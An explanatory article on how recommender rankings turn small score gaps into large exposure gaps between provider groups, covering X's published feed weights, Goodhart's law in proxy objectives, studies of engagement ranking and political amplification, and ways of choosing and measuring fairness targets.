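# Proxy objectives and distributional fairness in recommender ranking

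## How a recommender ranks, and how a small score gap becomes a large exposure gap

A recommender system selects items for a person from a collection too large to browse and puts them in order. The items may be posts, songs, products, advertisements or people looking for work. Each item has a provider, such as the post's author, the musician, the seller or the job candidate. People look mostly at the top of a list, so a ranking meant to serve the viewer also divides attention among providers. Sometimes one group of providers gets far more attention than another group whose items are nearly as good.

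Engineers can change how exposure is divided among groups. They choose a target distribution, the share of places or attention each group should receive, and adjust the order until the result comes close. LinkedIn has done this in its job-candidate search, and Meta in its delivery of housing advertisements. Following one request from start to finish is the easiest way to see what such an adjustment acts on.

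### One request, from retrieval to logging

The "For You" feed of the social network X is a good example because the company publishes much of its code. According to the documentation for the May release of *x algorithm* (X, 2026), when a user opens the feed, the software loads their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, a step called retrieval. Some candidates are recent posts from followed accounts. The rest come from a search of everyone else's posts, in which one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the software keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked.

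A larger model then scores what remains. For each candidate it predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a block and a report, and a formula combines the predictions:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Engineers then change the order of the scored items to meet some further aim, a step they call re-ranking. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes the settings that X published in August 2026. Under these settings, repeat appearances by one author lose up to 75% of their score, and posts from accounts the user does not follow lose 25%. Another rule lifts some fresh posts by authors with at most 1,000 followers to roughly 15th or 16th place if the posts have had few impressions (an impression is one showing to one user). This rule is a modest case of tuning toward a distribution, since it gives a class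 of providers more attention than they would get from predicted engagement alone.

Finally, the user sees the feed and reacts or scrolls past. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how the platform logs these reactions and trains the next model on the log. The log contains no responses to items that nobody saw, and a missing click on an item near the bottom may mean only that the user never scrolled that far.

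Most large platforms use some version of this sequence. *E2E-GRec* (2025) reports that the ranking stage usually optimizes clicks or viewing time, while the re-ranking stage accounts for diversity, fairness and revenue. Platforms split the work into stages for speed. *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, gives candidate pools of tens to hundreds of millions of items and a limit of some tens of milliseconds per stage, so a fast model has to narrow the pool before a slower one scores the remaining items.

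Tencent and others are now replacing parts of this cascade with generative models, which produce recommendations the way a language model produces text. One of Tencent's new models still scores each item separately, while another composes the whole list at once. The change may not divide attention more evenly, because a generated list still has a top and a bottom. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) argues that generative recommenders in effect still rank in a cascade, and that their design might amplify bias further.

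### What the score predicts

The August release included the working weights. Antipov lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link, against −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, so a small weight on it would have almost no effect. The company keeps adjusting the weights. By early December they were 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the public code.

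Suppose a user could be shown either of two posts, ranked under the August weights. A joke with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A post meant to start an argument, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. Even if the second post also had a one-in-5,000 chance of a report, which would lower its score by 0.047, it would still rank above the joke. The score does not account for which post the user would rather see.

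A score of this kind is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of a goal it cannot measure directly. The goal might be that users find their time well spent, or that employers find good staff. The system can log clicks and replies, but not whether either goal has been met.

In hiring, the score is supposed to express relevance, but relevance also needs a definition. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) adopts the standard one, in which a relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who make a given search find the applicant relevant. The paper notes in a footnote that a 0.03 advantage for men could come from 3% of employers being biased against women. A model could therefore predict relevance perfectly and still reproduce the bias. Many fairness rules also use relevance to represent what an item deserves, and *The Role of Relevance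 in Fair Ranking* (2023) objects that this "worthiness" remains undefined.

### Six candidates

To compare what providers get from a ranking, researchers give each rank a position weight, a number for how much attention that rank receives. A common choice is

position weight = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

which gives 1 for the first place, 0.5 for the third and 0.289 for the tenth. The exposure of an item is the attention it can expect from its position, here simply its position weight. A group's exposure is the mean over its members.

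Suppose an employer searches for a software engineer and the system finds three men (M1 to M3) and three women (W1 to W3).

| Rank | Candidate | Score | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | 0.82 | 1.000 |
| 2 | M2 | 0.81 | 0.631 |
| 3 | M3 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 4 | W1 | 0.79 | 0.431 |
| 5 | W2 | 0.78 | 0.387 |
| 6 | W3 | 0.77 | 0.356 |

The men's mean score is 0.81 and the women's 0.78, a gap of about 4%. The men's mean exposure is 0.710 and the women's 0.391, a gap of 45%.

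The example adapts one by Singh and Joachims, whose six applicants each score 0.02 lower, from 0.80 down to 0.75. They put the women's loss of exposure at 30%, but their formula gives 45%, whatever the base of the logarithm. They may have meant the absolute difference, which is close to 30% at 0.32.

The exposure gap arises because the scores determine only the ranking order. The women would have taken the last three places and received the same exposure, 0.391, whether they had scored 0.799, 0.798 and 0.797 or 0.10 each.

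The justification for sorting this way is the Probability Ranking Principle, under which items are ordered by their probability of relevance. If a list's usefulness is the sum of each item's score times its position weight, and the weights fall with rank, no other order gives a higher total. In the example the total is 2.647. Putting all three women first, with each group kept in its own order, lowers it by about 1%, to 2.619, and produces an exposure gap of the same size in the women's favor. A system that maximizes only usefulness will therefore produce a 45% difference in exposure for a 1% gain in that total. The case for tuning rests mostly on how small that gain is relative to the difference in exposure.

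Real scores can be this close together. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) collected lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, for *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* In one list, the scores run from 0.8686 to 0.8339. The last worker's score is 4% lower than the first's, but by the formula above, the last worker gets 71% less exposure. Scores in another list are more spread out, from 0.7771 to 0.6792, so they aren't this close in every search.

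The weights are an assumption, and the size of the gap depends heavily on them. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical review of the field, gives a similar example with four workers in which attention halves at each rank. The two groups have mean scores of 0.915 and 0.895, but total exposures of 0.75 and 0.1875. With the same halving, the three men above would get eight times the women's exposure, compared with less than twice as much under the logarithmic weights. A platform can try to measure how its users look at lists, but according to *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022), it may not always be possible to do this reliably for every ranking.

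The direction of a disparity can depend less on assumptions about user attention than its size does. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists* (Sapiezynski, Zeng, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) examined 412 result lists from a résumé search engine under different assumptions about how quickly a recruiter's attention falls off. About 6% of the lists looked biased against women and 3% against men regardless of the attention curve. At every setting sampled, the rankings under-represented women more often than men.

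De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate score concentrates attention at the top, because the concentration comes from ranking itself. Inaccurate scores add to it. In the four-worker example, the workers are equally relevant, and their scores differ by a few hundredths because of bias in the historical data. The employer cannot tell from the list whether that difference reflects relevance or bias.

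Training on logged clicks can then widen the gap. Suppose the position weight is the chance that an employer looks at a candidate, and the score is the chance of a click after looking. Over 100 searches, M1 collects 82 clicks and W1 collects 34. A model trained on those counts without correcting for position would learn a gap many times larger than the 0.03 difference in their scores.

This also limits what anyone can conclude from published code. X said it opened its code so that people could judge for themselves "whether the system is fair," as quoted in Social Media Today. The weights give information about what X rewards, but not about who receives the attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* made the same point about an earlier release, which multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Their reach might have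 grown by a smaller or larger factor, depending on how users responded and how the system reacted in turn, and only the company could have measured it.

### Users and providers, groups and individuals

The six candidates are providers, and the disparity among them is in who gets shown to employers. There can also be a disparity among users, in who gets to see an opportunity. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) calls these two concerns producer and consumer fairness, and gives an example of each. On the provider side, an analysis of the listening records of 330,000 users of a music service found that female artists made up 25% of the music people played. On the user side, a study led by the University of Southern California found that Facebook showed certain job advertisements disproportionately to men and others to women. A job site could present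 female candidates to employers as often as male ones while showing its female users fewer of the well-paid vacancies, so an audit of one side gives little information about the other.

Pitoura and colleagues also distinguish group fairness, which requires a system to treat groups similarly, from individual fairness, which requires it to treat any two similar people similarly. Under one strict version of individual fairness, the difference in treatment between two people must never exceed the difference between the people themselves, on an agreed measure of distance. The six-candidate list fails both tests, though in different places. The largest drop in exposure between neighbors is from M1 to M2, where a score difference of 0.01 reduces exposure by 37%. Both are men, so a comparison of group averages does not reveal this drop. Exposure falls by only 14% from M3 to W1, where the groups meet.

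Fairness rules designed for yes-or-no decisions miss this gap in exposure. All six candidates made the list, so counting who was selected shows perfect equality between men and women. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) follows Singh and Joachims in treating exposure as the right unit for hiring tools, because recruiters give the top candidates most of their attention whether or not they hire them.

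Tuning a ranking toward a target distribution may not help the groups concerned. *Fair ranking* describes two employers whose lists, taken together, give red and blue workers equal exposure. The second employer skips the blue worker in first place and considers the red workers below, so blue workers have worse chances despite equal exposure. The tuned number may also stop measuring what its designers chose it to measure. A group's share of exposure is, like a click, a proxy objective. It stands in for interviews, sales or an audience, and it is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone optimizes it.

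## Why maximizing a proxy score departs from the goal and shifts exposure between groups

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had moved in step with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) retell the episode in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* and argue that the law matters even more for machine learning, because training a model consists of optimizing a number. Ranking then optimizes again by showing only the items with the highest predictions from a large pool, and those predictions are also the most likely to be too high.

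### Four ways for a score to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

Noise in a score is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If a score is the goal plus an error, picking the highest scores favors both good items and lucky ones. The candidate at the top of an employer's list is probably good, but probably not quite as good as the score indicates. Every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can correct for it.

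In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. Suppose a video service finds that people who watch for forty minutes are more satisfied than people who watch for ten. If it then ranks for viewing time until sessions last five hours, it is relying on a relationship between viewing time and satisfaction that nobody has observed in sessions that long.

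Causal Goodhart occurs when a system intervenes to raise a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. A job site might notice that employers prefer candidates with complete profiles, because organized people tend to fill in every field. If the site prompts everyone to complete their profile, the scores rise but the candidates stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives the example of answer length, where informative answers may tend to be long, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

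In adversarial Goodhart, other people act to raise the score for their own ends. Thomas and Uminsky point to the markets for fake clicks, reviews and followers. Creators may also stay within the rules and make more of whatever the score rewards. A fairness metric can be gamed too, since a company that has to meet one may look for the easiest way to do so.

### How far the goal falls behind the score

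Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Write the score as

M = G + error

where G is the goal, meaning the value the item really has. Assume that G and the error are independent and normally distributed, that both average zero, and that G has a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of s. The variance of M is then 1 + s², and G contributes 1 of it, so the best estimate of G for an item with score M is

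expected G = M / (1 + s²)

An item that scores 3 has an expected value of 2.4 when s = 0.5 and 1.5 when s = 1. The shortfall grows in proportion to the score, but expected G keeps rising. A platform can therefore keep gaining by maximizing the score if normal noise is the proxy's only error.

M becomes less able to distinguish good items from very good ones as selection gets stricter. With s = 0.5, the correlation between M and G is 0.89 across all items, 0.53 among the top 1% and 0.41 among the top 0.01%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation approaches zero very slowly as the selected fraction α shrinks, roughly as 1 / (s√(2 ln(1/α))). But a feed that picks ten posts out of millions selects from so far out in the tail that the order of those ten carries much less information about their value than the overall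 correlation suggests. Under the usual position weights, the first post still gets about three and a half times the exposure of the tenth.

Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are rare but not negligible, produce a worse result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal G spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law. In one of their cases, the chance of an error larger than x falls as x to the power −2.5. With a cutoff of 5, an item with G = 1 needs an error above 4 to pass and an item with G = 0 needs one above 5, so the best item is about 1.7 times as likely to pass as the worst. With a cutoff of 50, the best item is only 5% more likely to pass. As the cutoff rises, the average G of the selected items therefore increases at first, then falls back toward 0.5, the average from picking at random.

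Among the items that pass the cutoff, score and goal can become negatively correlated, so that the worst items tend to have the highest scores. An item with a lower G needs a larger error to pass, and when errors follow a power law, an error that exceeds a higher threshold tends to exceed it by more. With a cutoff of 5, passing items with G = 0 score 3.3 above the cutoff on average, and those with G = 1 score only 2.7 above it.

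Past a certain point, maximizing M becomes harmful because stricter selection loses the gains from moderate selection, though in this model the outcome never gets worse than random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang get results worse than random only by letting the error depend on the goal, with the most extreme errors falling on the worst items. The average value of the selected items can then drop without limit. Much depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. If both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the score becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest-scoring items.

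It is hard to know which case applies to a real feed. X's score is a weighted sum of probabilities, so it is bounded and cannot itself produce a huge error. The error could come from the goal, if a post with ordinary predicted engagement did enormous harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility but call it speculative, because the error and the goal would probably not be independent, so their theorems for independent errors would not apply.

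They also simulate a small recommender whose suggestions gradually change the user's taste. The measure used by the recommender's designers underestimates the strength of this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal correlate at 0.8, which many teams would accept. The version that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among the versions is 56,539. They chose the simulation's parameters themselves and present it as only suggestive.

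*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports how often such reversals occurred in 30,400 simulated cases where software learned by trial and error to maximize a proxy reward. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. In the rest, it never dropped below an earlier peak. The percentage can't be applied to social media because the simulated environments were small and artificial, but it is evidence that the reversal isn't inevitable.

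### Unequal errors in two groups

So far every item has had the same amount of noise. Suppose instead that there are two groups with the same distribution of G, normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the platform knows less about one of them. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the precise group and 1 in the noisy group.

| | Precise group | Noisy group |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a raw score above 2.5 | 1.3% | 3.9% |
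| Share with a best estimate of G above 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Chance that a person with G = 2 passes the raw cutoff | 16% | 31% |
| Chance that a person with G = 2 passes the estimate cutoff | 60% | 16% |

With raw scores, three times as many members of the noisy group as of the precise group score above the cutoff, because larger errors push more people far up as well as far down. The noisy group's members who pass have a lower mean G, about 1.5 compared with 2.3 in the precise group.

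A careful engineer would replace each raw score with the best estimate of G, dividing by 1.25 in the precise group and by 2 in the noisy one. This reverses which group is favored. To pass the estimate cutoff, a person now needs a raw score of 1.875 in the precise group and 3 in the noisy group. The same reversal occurs at any cutoff above the average, where raw scores favor the noisy group and estimates favor the precise group.

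The correction serves the employer, since it picks the people with the highest expected value. But two equally good people, both with G = 2, now have chances of 60% and 16% of being picked, and they differ only in how much the platform knows about their group. Modern rankers are closer to this second case than to the first, because a model that predicts probabilities well gives middling predictions when it has little information, which has the same effect as the correction.

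*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives an example of this. A college has 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The model has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and it assigns 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants and assigns each of them a 10% chance. These probabilities are accurate on average within each group. If staff read applications in order of probability, they fill the class after about 556 files, all from the majority group. They read no files from the minority group, which has an expected 200 qualified applicants.

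One proposed fairness rule requires that, at every point in the ranking, the list contain the same fraction of each group's expected qualified members. A lottery would achieve this on average but would ignore the model's predictions about individual candidates. The proposed algorithm instead sorts each group by estimated probability of being qualified, then fills each place in the list with the top remaining candidate from whichever group keeps the two fractions closest. Nobody has to decide beforehand which group is disadvantaged.

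For the college, equal fractions would mean about 416 majority and 84 minority students. To find them, staff would need to read roughly 460 majority files and 840 minority files, a total of 1,300 instead of 556. The trade-off can be much smaller. In another of the paper's examples, with 17 candidates in one group and eight in the other, the model predicts four suitable people in each group. The four most probable candidates all come from the better-documented group and include 3.3 suitable people on average. The proposed rule finds 3.0, with 1.8 from the better-documented group and 1.2 from the other. Allocating places in proportion to group size finds 3.2, but only 0.6 from the less-documented group, so a rule based only on group sizes does not fix the problem.

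Reading the uncertain candidates also produces data about them, which could reduce the uncertainty next time. But the method assumes that the probabilities are accurate within each group and that human reviewers then judge everyone correctly. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that models trained on logs can systematically underestimate items tied to minority users, niche interests or creators the platform has rarely shown. Adjusting for noise would not correct this kind of error, because it does not average out to zero.

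### When clicks conflict with considered preferences

A platform could measure clicks without error and still misjudge what its users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in their model tries to make users better off but can observe only what they do.

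The model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and treats system 2's judgment as what the user really wants. Items arrive one at a time. While system 2 remains interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Consuming any item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. With probability p, which the paper calls the "moreishness" of the content, the item appeals to system 1 and the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything.

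A visit therefore has two phases. The user first views 1/(1 − q) items on average while still interested, and then another p/(1 − p) on impulse, which bring no value and still cost W each. Adding the phases gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user does not visit at all. The following cases set W at 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
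|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Holds interest for longer | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 6 |

Suppose the platform tries out new content and visits grow from 10 items to 14. The net value to the user may have risen from 5 to 7 or fallen from 5 to 1, and the visit length is the same either way. If the platform keeps raising p from the starting point, visits reach 15 items just as the net value reaches zero, and the user quits if p rises any further. The platform's charts would show steady growth followed by an abrupt departure.

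The last row is included because appeals to impulse are not always bad. If moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, net value rises until p reaches 0.5, then declines. Visits are longest near p = 0.9, where the user gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only up to p = 0.5, as in extremal Goodhart.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a simple model in which items don't vary systematically during a visit, users can foresee the average benefit of visiting, and habits don't build up. The model doesn't include provider groups. But if one group's items are more moreish than another's, and users on reflection value both equally, a ranking that rewards session length will move exposure toward the first group. An outsider who re-ranks the feed with a browser add-on will do no better with only clicks as evidence. Other evidence is needed, and the obvious way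 to get it is to ask people.

### Experiments on engagement ranking

Platforms used to say openly that they took engagement as a sign of satisfaction. Thomas and Uminsky quote a 2012 post in which Google reasoned that if people were watching more YouTube, they must be happier with what they had found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, later argued that this approach rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who stop trusting other media stay on YouTube longer.

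Facebook tried a different proxy in January 2018, when it reweighted its News Feed toward what it called "meaningful social interactions," giving more credit to comments and reshares and less to passive viewing. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which company researchers warned that the new weights favored angry and divisive posts. People also comment when they are angry, although comments may well be closer to social connection than viewing time is.

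Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten in the user's engagement-ranked feed, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets shows what the ranking adds to users' own choice of whom to follow.

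Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations, SD) and more hostility toward a political out-group (0.24 SD). They made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). Readers also reported feeling somewhat happier after ranked tweets, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Participants wanted to see the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (0.18 SD).

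The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But most of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility aimed at those opponents stayed at about the same level. Choosing a proxy closer to what users say they want therefore took exposure away from one group of providers. A variant that broke ties against hostile tweets reduced the hostility without taking exposure away from that group. Both feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so neither result shows what a platform could do with its whole pool. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users as a whole.

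Ratings of single tweets can't show whether a feed changes people over time. A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes, although people used the platforms less. For some years this was the strongest evidence for engagement ranking, or at least against the worst fears about it.

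Newer experiments complicate these findings. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment where rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more ideologically extreme material. The paper also describes a field study that used a browser extension to re-rank posts without the platform's help. Moving posts with partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up the ranking increased affective polarization, or dislike of the other political side, and moving them down reduced it.

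In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), consenting users of Facebook, X and Reddit installed an extension that applied one of five alternative rankings. Four aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth added news. Three of the ten outcomes named in advance changed by a statistically significant amount: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and active time. Polarization fell, and the trial found no loss of engagement. A platform that maximizes engagement could apparently have had a less divisive feed while losing little or no engagement, at least over the length of the trial.

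In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking that X itself ran. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD. The team found no significant effect on polarization or wellbeing in either direction. The extra engagement seems to have neither improved wellbeing, as platforms assume, nor harmed it, as critics expect, though seven weeks is a short time to change how satisfied people are with their lives.

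### Unequal amplification of political groups

A ranking that pursues engagement also divides attention among political groups, whether or not anyone has chosen how. The largest measurement comes from Twitter. When the company introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which Twitter employees and a paid consultant helped to write, compares that group with a sample of other users. The comparison covers tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. The paper defines

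amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

so that 0% means equal reach and 100% means double.

In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that engagement ranking favors the extremes.

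The disparity disappears at the level of individual politicians, where Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between a legislator's party and that legislator's amplification. The two results are compatible because a party's reach counts each user once, even if that user sees several of its members. Suppose two members of a party each reach 100 users on chronological feeds, with no overlap, and 200 on ranked ones. Each member's amplification is 100%. If their ranked audiences don't overlap either, the party's reach goes from 200 to 400, and its amplification is also 100%. If the ranking shows both members to the same 200 users, the party's reach stays at 200, and its amplification is 0%. An auditor could therefore find a disparity or none in the same data, depending on whether they measure amplification for each party as a whole or for each politician.

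Huszár and colleagues could not determine the cause of the gaps they measured. Parties use Twitter differently, and a party whose tweets draw more replies would gain from an engagement score even if the score had no political preference built into it. The measured gaps may also be too small, since users on the chronological feed still saw what ranked-feed users had chosen to share.

The trial by Gauthier and colleagues provides more recent data, from 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Participants' browsers recorded the first 100 posts of each feed, and the average shares are shown below. The categories overlap, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

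| Posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm favored conservative posts over liberal ones, but the largest change was for news outlets, which lost more than half of their share, while activists and entertainers gained. Posts in the algorithmic feed had far more likes (an average of 13,212 against 2,781), as expected from a ranking built on engagement. It is less clear whether predicted engagement alone explains the political tilt. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and X has since changed its ranking.

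Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 SD on a combined index, but their party loyalties did not change. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. The team attributes this asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. New users of the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too, while people who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the trial began, so an unmeasured difference between them may also contribute to the asymmetry. If the team's explanation is right, the 2020 Facebook and Instagram study could have found no effect because its participants had already used a ranked feed for years and kept following the same accounts during a few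 weeks without one.

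## Choosing a target distribution and measuring the distance to it

Twitter's researchers measured amplification against a chronological feed, which nobody had proposed as a fair division of attention. A platform that wants to correct a disparity needs a target distribution. The algorithms in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) accept any target, whether it comes from the makeup of a population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. They do not help a platform choose a target, and the same list can fall short of one target and exceed another.

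### Four possible targets

The simplest target gives every group an equal share of exposure. It requires no data beyond group membership, and it works best when the groups are about the same size. If a search finds 90 men and 10 women and each group receives half the exposure, the average woman gets nine times as much as the average man. The outcome also depends on how the groups are defined, because splitting one of two groups in half raises its combined share from a half to two-thirds.

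Some researchers use "equal exposure" for a different rule, under which the average exposure per member must be the same in each group. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) defines group unfairness as the difference between these averages. With 90 men and 10 women, this rule gives the women 10% of the total exposure instead of 50%. The two rules agree for the six job candidates only because there are three men and three women.

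Another option is to match each group's share of some population. Singh and Joachims give the example of an image search for "CEO", where users may treat the results as a sample of the world. They cite a study finding that biased image results affect people's beliefs about occupations. But someone has to choose the population, and women are half of all adults but a much smaller share of chief executives. Results split evenly between men and women would misinform a user who wants to know who runs companies, while results that match the share among chief executives would show every user the existing imbalance.

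In hiring, the main objection to population shares is that they ignore qualifications. If the population is everyone on the site, the top results for midwives and for roofers must have the same proportion of women. Researchers call this rule demographic parity, and even a perfect predictor of suitability would usually violate it.

LinkedIn instead uses the makeup of the qualified pool, meaning everyone who matches the recruiter's search criteria. In an example from Geyik and colleagues, 32,000 men and 48,000 women match, so the target is 40% men and 60% women. A top 100 with that makeup includes one in 800 of the qualified people in each group. With 20 men and 80 women, it would include one in 1,600 of the qualified men and one in 600 of the qualified women. The case for this target is that it gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of being included, a principle known as equal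 opportunity.

The argument depends on how well the pool represents the people who are qualified. Geyik and colleagues describe the match with equal opportunity as rough, because they have to assume that anyone who meets the search criteria is qualified. Suppose that half of the people who could do a job are women, but retrieval finds 80% of the men and 40% of the women, perhaps because the women describe the same work in different words. The pool is then one-third women. A list that is also one-third women meets the target exactly, and a metric that compares the list with the pool will show no disparity.

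The last option is exposure in proportion to merit. An item that is twice as relevant gets twice the attention, and a group's target is its share of the total merit. Singh and Joachims connect this to freedom of speech, since a search engine affects whether speakers reach the people who would want to hear them. A proportional rule would give speakers with nearly equal merit about the same exposure.

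Any bias in the scores carries over into a merit-based target. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) warn that if authors from underrepresented groups tend to receive lower relevance grades, a target built on those grades will give them too little exposure. Zehlike and colleagues use the SAT, a US college admissions test, to show how hard it is to tell whether a score is biased. In 2015 the average mathematics score was 598 for Asian test-takers, 534 for white, 457 for Latino and 428 for Black test-takers. An admissions officer might interpret the gaps as real differences in preparation or as the result of unequal schooling that hides equal ability.

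Zehlike and colleagues describe two opposite assumptions about scores. One, "what you see is what you get", is that scores reflect true quality with little distortion, and the other, "we are all equal", is that any difference in scores between groups comes from how they were measured. Data can't show which assumption is right, because nobody observes true quality directly. A merit-based target therefore depends on a belief about the scores, and the people who set the target should state that belief.

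Making exposure proportional to a score also requires the score to have a meaningful zero. Based on raw scores from one section of the SAT, the average Black test-taker would be due 80% of the exposure of the average white test-taker. But the lowest possible score is 200, and counting only the points above 200 lowers the figure to 68%. This problem affects test scores and star ratings but not probabilities of relevance.

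The women among the six candidates are half of the pool and have 49.1% of the total merit, but they get 35.5% of the exposure. They fall short by about 14 percentage points whether the target is equal shares, pool shares or merit. A population target could reverse this conclusion. If a quarter of all software engineers were women, the same list would give women more than their share.

### Measures that count places

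Choosing a target also requires deciding where in the ranking it applies. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate this with eight college applicants, four men and four women, of whom the top four get interviews. By score, the top four are three men and one woman. Replacing the lowest-scoring of these men with the next-highest-scoring woman makes the set half women and reduces its total score from 47 to 45. The first two interviews still go to men, so an admissions officer who wants balance at every stage must also move a woman up to second place.

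Geyik and colleagues measure the makeup of the first k places with a quantity called Skew:

Skew@k of a group = ln(group's share of the top k ÷ group's target share)

A Skew of zero means the group has exactly its target share. With a 50% target, the women's Skew in the top four is ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69, and the men's is ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41. The logarithm puts half the target and double the target at the same distance from zero. In the paper's example, men hold 20% of the places and their target is 40%, which also gives ln(0.5). The paper gives the result as about −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm, so published Skew values can be compared only after checking which base they use.

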